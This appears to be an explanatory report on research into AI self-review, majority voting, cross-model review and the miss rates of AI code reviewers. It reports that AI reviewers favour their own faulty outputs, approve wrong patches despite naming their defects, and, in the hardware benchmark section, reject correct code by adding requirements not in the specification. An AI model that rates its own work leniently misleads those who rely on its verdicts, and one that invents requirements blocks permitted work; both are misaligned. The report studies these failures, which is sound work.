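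One part of the experiment tested judging separately from sampling. Each model wrote eight solutions and then picked the one it considered most likely to be correct. Taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions did better than the model's pick, by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model and by 5.3 and 17.3 for the middle one. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three quarters of the time. For the 7B model, the gaps were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models may therefore judge well enough to match the most common answer, but these results don't show whether frontier models would beat it.

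A review step can also fail without anyone noticing. In Reflexion, the model judges its own answer and tries again if it finds fault. The smallest model approved every answer it wrote, so it never made a second attempt.

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tried to make revision more competitive by stopping it once the model reproduced its solution word for word. Their method then starts a fresh solution, and finally takes a vote over all the finished ones. With the same amount of computing, it tied with plain voting on three of five sets of competition mathematics problems and lost by up to 7.3 points on the other two. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, plain voting did better for all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

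Revision improved the individual mathematics solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but it used computing that could have produced more votes, so the method collected only about one sixth as many votes as plain voting. Revision without fresh attempts did worse. On one benchmark, revising only the first four solutions gave 81.5%, compared with 84.6% for both the combined method and plain voting.

Bilal and colleagues found that the balance between answers repaired and answers broken by revision largely predicted whether voting or the combined method would do better. Where revision broke more answers than it repaired, voting was 8.7 points better on average. Where revision had a net repair rate above 0.25%, the combined method was ahead by 1.3 points. In two tests with a Gemma model, the combined method led by 7.0 to 14.5 points, but there revision had mostly repaired the format. Only 37% to 41% of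 the original solutions presented their final answer in the required form, which a better first prompt might have fixed.

In one test, the combined method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting at the same accuracy. But that setup ran only a few attempts at a time. Votes don't depend on one another, so with enough hardware they can all run at once, whereas a revision has to wait for its draft.

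### When majority voting fails

Majority voting can't correct an error that most samples share. If three of eight samples are right and the other five give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins, and drawing more samples will probably make its lead look more convincing.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often this happens in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so he used two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning switched on or off. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random would be the same:

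**C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)**

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and *nₐ* is the number that give a particular wrong answer *a*. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them identical and the other two different from those and from each other, C is 6/20, or 0.3.

C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On competition mathematics, the smaller model's C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This average covers a different set of problems when a model makes fewer errors, so Althoubi repeated the test on problems that both versions often got wrong. C rose again in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

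But reasoning did not make voting less useful overall, because it also reduced the number of problems that voting would get wrong. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On competition mathematics, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain count.

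An audit might catch errors that a vote misses, but only if it can produce or recognize a better answer. Ma and Zhang tested this on 150 competition mathematics questions with three open reasoning models. Their starting point was a vote over 16 responses, which was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so a reviewer who only chooses among existing answers can fix at most 43% of these errors.

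Ma and Zhang then obtained eight new answers and replaced the voted answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. The new answers came from further reasoning by the same model, from programs it wrote and the researchers ran, or from a second model. The table gives approximate results per 100 cases when five of the eight had to agree.

| Source of the new answers | Rescues | Regressions | Net gain |
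|---|---|---|---|
| Further reasoning, same model | 0.7 | under 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Executed programs, same model | 2.8 | 0.7 | +2.1 |
| More accurate second model | 9.0 | 0.4 | +8.6 |
| Less accurate second model | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 |

Further reasoning and executed programs each used eight more attempts by the same model, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference between them. Requiring six programs to agree instead of five removed all the observed regressions and kept most of the rescues (2.6 per 100 cases). In a separate test with one of the models, running its programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict what the same programs would print changed no votes. This suggests that execution itself helped, though the changed votes came from only five questions.

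The more accurate second model produced by far the most rescues, although the combination showed no clear gain over using that model alone.

### Reasoning models have already checked their work

Reasoning models already check their work during a single attempt, so a separate audit can only add to that checking. In Althoubi's comparison, switching on reasoning cut the share of mostly wrong problems by nearly two thirds without a separate review, which suggests how much a longer attempt can achieve.

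The errors that remain are also hard for the same model to fix. When the vote was wrong in Ma and Zhang's test, five or more of the eight new responses agreed on a different answer in only 4.5% of cases. They confirmed the wrong answer in 31% of cases and split in 60%, with no answer getting five votes. When the vote was correct, they split in only about 10% of cases. A second round of reasoning may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for correcting them. If the new answers disagree, the question probably needs a tool, a source or a person.

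There is little direct evidence on whether a longer single attempt beats a draft and audit of the same total length. The closest evidence is a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites. They gave a single model and a group of debating models the same amount of reasoning text, and the single model matched or beat the group. No published test appears to make this comparison for a separate audit with late-2026 frontier models.

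### Repairing code or writing it again

In programming, unlike in mathematics, tests can often show which attempt works, so no vote is needed. The alternative to repairing a faulty program is to keep writing new ones until one passes. A repair has an advantage over a fresh attempt because it can use the test's error message, which is evidence from outside the model.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using models of that time. When a program failed a test, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. The baseline wrote the same total number of programs, all from scratch. On 300 programming challenges, GPT-4 did 5% better than the baseline when it wrote ten drafts and repaired each failure once, but 3% worse when it wrote two drafts and repaired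 each failure ten times. Writing more drafts helped more than repeatedly repairing a few, probably because a varied set was more likely to include one that was nearly right.

GPT-3.5 gained little overall on the same challenges, but beat its baseline by up to 34% on the hardest ones. Olausson and colleagues concluded that the weak point was explaining the fault. They asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations and 33.3% with its own. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80.

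Newer models seem to make better use of error messages. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave four models up to five attempts at each of 164 short Python problems, either repairing one program or writing five separate ones. Repair solved more problems for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). The approaches tied at 92.7% for Qwen3 32B, and fresh attempts solved more for the small Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Where the results differed, the gap was only four to six problems. The repair runs always chose the most likely next token, while the fresh attempts used random sampling, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

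Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but the comparison is uneven. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the other run made five fresh attempts at every problem, even if the first was correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, that meant about 236 attempts for repair and 820 fresh attempts. The same tests could have been used to stop the fresh attempts after the first success. If first samples passed as often as first drafts did, the fresh attempts would then have taken roughly 80,000 tokens, fewer than the 112,000 that repair used. The comparison therefore doesn't show that repair uses fewer tokens, though it may still solve slightly more problems.

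The success of repair also depends on how much information the error message gives. Across the seven models in Arimbur's wider experiment, repair fixed about 77% of the programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the message identifies, and about 45% of those that ran but gave the wrong result, where the message may give little information about the cause. Some of the gains also came from weak first attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, by 17.1 points, partly because the reasoning text in its first attempts had sometimes prevented the scoring program from extracting its code.

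Both studies used short, self-contained problems with complete tests. No published study appears to have compared an audit with a better first attempt at equal cost for pull requests in large software projects, where tests are often incomplete and a change can affect many files.

### No equal-cost test for long documents

No such comparison appears to exist for long documents such as research reports. Majority voting doesn't carry over, because no two reports are identical and there is no single answer to count. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests instead having a model write several independent drafts, then making one more call to select or combine the best material. An audited report would have to beat the result of that process using the same number of tokens. Until someone runs this test, a finding that audited reports are better than unaudited ones can't separate the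 effect of the audit from that of the extra computing.

The closest available evidence is about how to organize a review. *The More the Better?* (2026) compares a single AI reviewer with a team that divides up a financial review. It recommends comparing the team with one reviewer that examines the case three times, since both use the same number of calls. With one Qwen model, the team was not significantly more accurate than the single reviewer under one set of reasoning instructions, and it was less accurate without them. The experiment starts from finished material, so it doesn't show whether the effort would have been better spent on writing the document.

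## Does a fresh session or a different model audit better?

In most of the comparisons so far, the model that wrote the draft also reviewed it. A user can easily change the reviewer by pasting the draft into a new session or sending it to another company's model. In theory, either change helps because a reviewer catches more errors when it is independent of the drafter.

Researchers suspect four causes of poor self-review. A model that can still see the conversation behind a draft may give the earlier reasoning too much weight. If that conversation is long, the model also tends to make poorer use of information in the middle of it. A model may prefer its own output to that of other models, and it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A fresh session removes the old conversation, but the model keeps the same preferences and gaps in its knowledge. A different model helps with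 those only if its own are different.

### Showing a model its own error as someone else's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. Each test put the same wrong statement in one of two places. In one version it was part of the user's message, for example a question about 1 + 1 followed by "The answer is 3", and the model replied. In the other version it was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. A model that corrected the error only in the user's message had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it. Tsui measured this failure as a "blind spot":

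**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)**

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 40% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not use extended reasoning. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

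Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In common collections of training conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large collections of reasoning-model output, the typical example contains 30 to 170 such words.

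The simplest remedy, adding the word "Wait" after the error, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

These figures probably overstate how much a model loses by reviewing its own work. Tsui gave the models a chance to notice the error as they continued their replies but did not ask for a review, and asking for one may have much the same effect as "Wait". The main result also depends on errors that the models had not made themselves. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

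In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their own code changes. The models were worse at telling working changes from failing ones in the conversation where they had written the code than in a fresh one. They scored 0.89 to 0.92 in the original conversation and 0.99 in the fresh one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

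### A fresh session with the same model

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared a fresh session with other kinds of self-review on 30 pieces of Korean-language work by Claude Opus 4.6, made up of ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For instance, one function for counting business days included Saturdays, and one script credited a technical standard to the wrong company. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

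| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single review, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review, same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

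F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything or by reporting only one obvious error. A precision of 90% and a recall of 10% give an F1 of 18%, whereas their ordinary average is 50%. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the results, so the figures in the table don't match the formula exactly.

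The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single self-review. The paper's first version claimed an advantage over both. Song later excluded one run of the single self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they might not have been genuine model output. That run had the lowest score of the three, 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session's advantage over the single self-review statistically significant. The fresh session's score also varied widely, from 37.2% in the first run to 23.7% in the third, and it ranked first only in the first run.

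A new session with just the original request scored lower than the single self-review, although Song did not test that difference for significance. If the old conversation were the main obstacle, this new session should also have beaten the self-review. Language may have affected the results too, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean, many of those in new sessions were in English, and the scoring program compared them all with a Korean answer key.

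Recall was low in every condition. Even in the best one, reviewers found an average of only 1.4 of the five errors in each piece. Some of the errors were probably hard to find, but the scoring may also have missed valid findings because it relied on line numbers and shared keywords. It could also credit a comment that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. Unplanted flaws also make the precision uncertain, as in Litvak's study.

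A fresh session can still miss errors, as the reviews of the paper's own draft show. One new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that contradicted the tables. Another session, which focused on the references, then found that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. The first reviewer had read the same references without questioning them. Both sessions were fresh, so the narrower assignment may better explain the second reviewer's success.

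### Do models favour their own work?

A model may approve its own faulty work even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could check, such as using no commas or passing a particular code test. They divided the rate at which a model wrongly passed its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

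On code tests, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. Two of the 12 models had ratios slightly below 1. GPT-5 correctly judged 97% of all the tests, so its high ratio partly reflects how rarely it approved other models' faulty code. On simple writing instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were significantly above it.

A model may have a high ratio for reasons other than favouring its own style. For example, if GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it may write code that fits the misreading and later approve the code because it misreads the problem the same way. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

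Self-preference also appears on tasks where no program can check the answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, each placed its own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even models whose answers ranked near the bottom favoured their own. Knowing which model wrote an answer did not explain the bias, so hiding the model's name would probably not remove it.

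Evidence from real software projects is harder to interpret. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that AI products had written and AI products had reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some receiving both kinds of review. Three of the four reviewers with enough data left an average of 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's work than on other products' work. These averages don't suggest leniency, but a few heavily commented pull requests accounted for most of the difference, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of code.

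Without an answer key, the study can't show which reviewers found more bugs. Different products may also use the same model, and a single product may use several.

### Different models make many of the same mistakes

A second model adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the drafter. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. The best available reviewer may therefore share more errors with a strong drafter than a weaker reviewer would.

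The overlap can be larger in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote among 15 models was only 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models also shared some wrong answers on hard science questions, which both gave with high confidence, but that test had only 46 questions, too few to measure the overlap well.

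Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The estimate uses a standard formula, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors:

**effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*φ*)**

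With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. But the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

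### Why two reviewers who each miss 30% don't jointly miss 9%

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 30 errors the first missed, so nine errors get past both.

In practice, some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 25 of the errors are subtle and 75 are obvious, and each reviewer misses 90% of the subtle ones and 10% of the obvious ones. Each still misses 30 errors on average, 22.5 subtle and 7.5 obvious. But both miss the same 81% of the subtle errors and 1% of the obvious ones, about 21 errors in total, even though neither reviewer influenced the other.

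Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

**share missed by both = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*·√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))·√(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))**

When both reviewers miss 30%, this simplifies to 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that escape both, out of 100 |
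|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.26 | 14.5 |
| 0.36 | 16.6 |
| 0.57 (the subtle and obvious errors above) | 21 |
| 1 | 30 |

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answer. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of inferring the verdicts, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

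The formula helps explain why a more diverse pair may catch only slightly more errors. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of missed errors by about two out of 100. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with one that misses only 20% of the errors reduces it by four. A different model that is also a weaker reviewer may therefore let more errors through.

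### Does a different model find more errors?

The broadest evidence in favour of a different model comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. One model answered a question and another accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers measured the benefit as:

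**gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct**

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and 85% of the answers the reviewer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. This is an estimate of how much accuracy would rise if the model kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer.

Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. The more closely two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often the reviewer accepted wrong answers. Self-review added almost nothing for strong reasoning models, which already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for older models. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, consistent with the earlier results on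 tasks that are easy to check.

Some of the advantage may come from differences in ability rather than independence. A strong model reviewing other families is often reviewing weaker models, which make more errors and probably more obvious ones. The gain also measures only how well the reviewer filters answers, not whether it could repair them.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested different models as reviewers on the same 30 longer pieces of work and 150 planted errors as before. The best reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%. Every reviewer from another company did better than Claude on the tutorials, while Claude in a fresh session scored highest on code.

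Different models found partly different errors. One Claude review found 56 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions together found only 64. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses were unrelated, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that using different models caused it, because GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer. In the pieces where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. A different model can also introduce its own false alarms. By Song's rough classification, about 9% of the false alarms from outside reviewers came from the reviewer's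 own assumptions, most often that a real feature or tool did not exist.

To separate the effect of independence from that of ability, researchers would need several equally capable models, each reviewing its own drafts and the others'. Lu and colleagues come closest, but they used short questions and models that are now old. The claim that a reviewer does better because it is a different model is still an assumption for long documents and code from current frontier models. The evidence better supports running any second review in a fresh session rather than continuing the old one. If a different model is used, its record of finding errors in similar work is probably a better basis for choosing it than which company made it.

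## How many faulty code changes do AI reviewers let through?

The share of faulty code changes that AI reviewers let through depends heavily on the kind of fault. When a short program has a bug that an ordinary test would expose, most of the recent AI reviewers approve only a few percent of the faulty versions. When a faulty change has already passed its tests, they may approve it about half the time. Much of the code that companies now give to AI reviewers resembles the second case, but the figures these companies publish mostly count comments that developers acted on, not bugs that nobody caught.

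### Short programs with visible bugs

Mahmud's hardware benchmark contains 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one faulty. A reviewer saw the specification and a single module of 6 to 134 lines, and could not run the code. In 97 pairs the faulty module was a failed attempt by another model, and in the other 17 engineers had planted the bug. Every faulty module failed a simulation test. These are results for six of the 12 models:

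| Reviewer | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models passed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. The weaker ones did so partly because they rejected code readily. GPT-4.1, for example, passed fewer faulty modules than Claude Haiku but also rejected more than half of the correct ones. When models rejected correct code, they had often misapplied a rule of the hardware language or added a requirement, for example about timing, that was not in the specification.

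Part of the problem was that the standard prompt asked for a verdict before a reason. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. When Mahmud asked three models that normally answer briefly to give the reason first, their accuracy rose by 8 points on average. When he also told them to trace the signals step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. The step-by-step instruction didn't help when the verdict still came first. A majority vote over five reviews by the same model didn't help either, because all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules.

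Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found a false acceptance rate of about 1% on short Python and Java programs with planted bugs. Both sets of tasks are easier than most code review because the reviewer can read the whole program and has a written specification of what it should do, and the fault is large enough for a standard test to detect.

### Patches that had already passed their tests

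Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. The tasks came from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and every patch had passed its tests. To find the faulty patches, they used a strengthened set of tests that other researchers had built from the official fixes. After correcting some of the resulting labels, they counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

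Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch once at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewer had the original bug report and the project's code with the patch applied. It could run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests that determined the labels. The reviewer was instructed in the prompt to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, not for style.

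| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
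| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the 55 wrong patches. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such patches could plausibly be between about 33% and 58%.

More effort helped the reviewers catch wrong patches. At high effort, Opus caught 13 that it had accepted at low effort and missed one that it had caught at low effort. Shen and colleagues preregistered this hypothesis for Opus but analyzed Sonnet and Haiku the same way only after collecting the data, so the evidence for Opus is stronger. Haiku showed a similar gain, while Sonnet's narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, while the smaller models kept improving up to high effort.

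Opus approved some patches at low effort with hardly any checking. It did no extended thinking in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, and it approved all 18 patches. Twelve of them were correct, so its low rate of false rejection at that setting partly reflects approval by default.

### What such a reviewer does to a stream of patches

Over half of the patches in the experiment were wrong, a much larger share than a project would normally receive. By Shen and colleagues' count, the strengthened tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original ones. If *e* is again the share of drafts that are wrong, and *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and correct drafts that the reviewer flags, the result for such a stream is:

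**share of accepted patches that are correct = (1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)]**

Out of 1,000 patches, 833 are correct and 167 are wrong. At high effort, Opus accepts 33 of every 35 correct patches, or about 785, and 25 of every 55 wrong ones, or about 76. Of the 861 patches it accepts, 91.2% are correct, compared with 83.3% without review. At low effort, 87.5% of accepted patches are correct. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, high-effort review would raise the correct share from 50% to 67.5%.

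Out of every 1,000 patches, the review rejects about 91 wrong ones and lets 76 through. It also rejects 48 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections are mistaken, even though it rejects only 6% of correct patches. If a team used it as the last check before merging, about one in 11 of the patches it merged would be faulty.

### How many of the wrong patches were really wrong?

The study's main weakness is that the strengthened tests used to judge patches derive from the official fixes, so some may require behaviour that the bug report doesn't mention. Shen and colleagues had already relabelled seven patches as correct because the failing test checked an unspecified detail, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. They then had a model judge whether the bug report required the behaviour that each remaining test checked. The model judged that it did for only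 6 of the 55 wrong patches, that it did not for 32, and that 14 were unclear. The other three had no failing test because their faults were found by comparison with the official fix.

| Does the bug report require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus, low effort | Accepted by Opus, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 |
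| No failing test | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With the 32 doubtful patches excluded, Opus accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches (35%) at high effort and 13 at low effort. The difference is no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample is so small.

If those 32 patches were correct, Opus's false rejections at high effort would also rise from 2 of 35 (6%) to 17 of 67 (25%), because it rejected 15 of the 32. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a patch can break something that the bug report doesn't mention. The judgments are also uncertain because they came from a single model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was one of the models under test.

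Reviewers sometimes described a defect but accepted the patch anyway, perhaps because they judged that the bug report did not require different behaviour. Across all nine settings, they accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those cases their feedback described the defect that the failing test checked for. At high effort, Opus named the tested defect in 36 of 55 wrong patches (65%), rejecting 22 of the 36 and accepting 14. A developer who read its comments would have learned of all 36 defects, but an automatic gate that used only the verdict would have discarded the warnings about the 14 accepted patches.

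Most rejections had a sound basis. The AI reviewers rejected 205 wrong patches, and they identified the tested defect in 146 of those cases and part of it in another 23. They also rejected 27 correct patches, but in 18 of those cases they pointed to a real flaw that the official fix shares. Models also classified all of these rejections, and no person checked the classifications.

Django is also a well-known public project, and Opus appeared to have memorized many of its fixes. Given only the bug report, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that were in the official fixes but not in the report. Yet at high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it could fully reproduce, compared with 31% for the rest. It may have approved patches that resembled the fix it had memorized, or those bugs may have been harder. Either way, the rates could differ for private code.

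The lead author develops Trust My Bot, a system for running AI agents that includes a review step of this kind, and a second author belongs to the same organization. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. However, the main finding does little to promote automated review, and the authors have published the verdicts and labels.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

The difference between 3% and 45% probably comes more from the errors than from the reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5, which was tested in both experiments, missed 3.5% of the faulty hardware modules without being able to run them, and 51% of the wrong Django patches when working at high effort with tools.

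An AI reviewer's miss rate on untested code is a poor guide to its miss rate after testing, because tests remove the faults that are easiest to see. For example, suppose a reviewer misses 5% of obvious faults and 50% of subtle ones. If 80 of 100 faulty changes have obvious faults and 20 have subtle ones, it misses 4 of the obvious and 10 of the subtle, or 14% in total. If tests first catch the 80 obvious faults, the reviewer misses 10 of the remaining 20. Its miss rate rises to 50%, even though fewer faulty changes get through.

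Results on bugs from real projects fit this explanation. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The AI reviewers could explore and run the code, but did not know that it contained a bug. A panel of models then checked whether any of a reviewer's five highest-ranked comments identified the bug. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but 64.2% of those that had escaped that review and were discovered afterwards.

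After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. Bugs were also harder to find in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. On two large private code collections at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. There, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but that difference explained only a fifth of the drop.

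Reviewers usually looked in the right file. The strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug itself in only 56.2%. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models took this as evidence of what the code did. Running the code could expose such a mismatch, but only about 8% of the reviewers' steps involved running code.

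Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower detection rates in *CR-Bench-v2*. They traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified back to the pull requests that introduced them, and the best reviewers found only about a third. Those reviewers used older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and the simpler of the two set-ups was one model call with the text of the change. The bugs had also been merged and reported later, so the fairer comparison is with Yang and colleagues' second group, in which GPT-5.4 found 45.4% when it could explore the project.

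### Why deployed reviewers keep quiet about possible bugs

Companies that build review tools don't simply try to find as many bugs as possible. OpenAI trained a reviewer as part of its coding agent, Codex, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a deliberate choice of precision over recall. Their reasoning is that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, at which point it catches nothing. They want each comment to have a high expected value, which they define as:

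**value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

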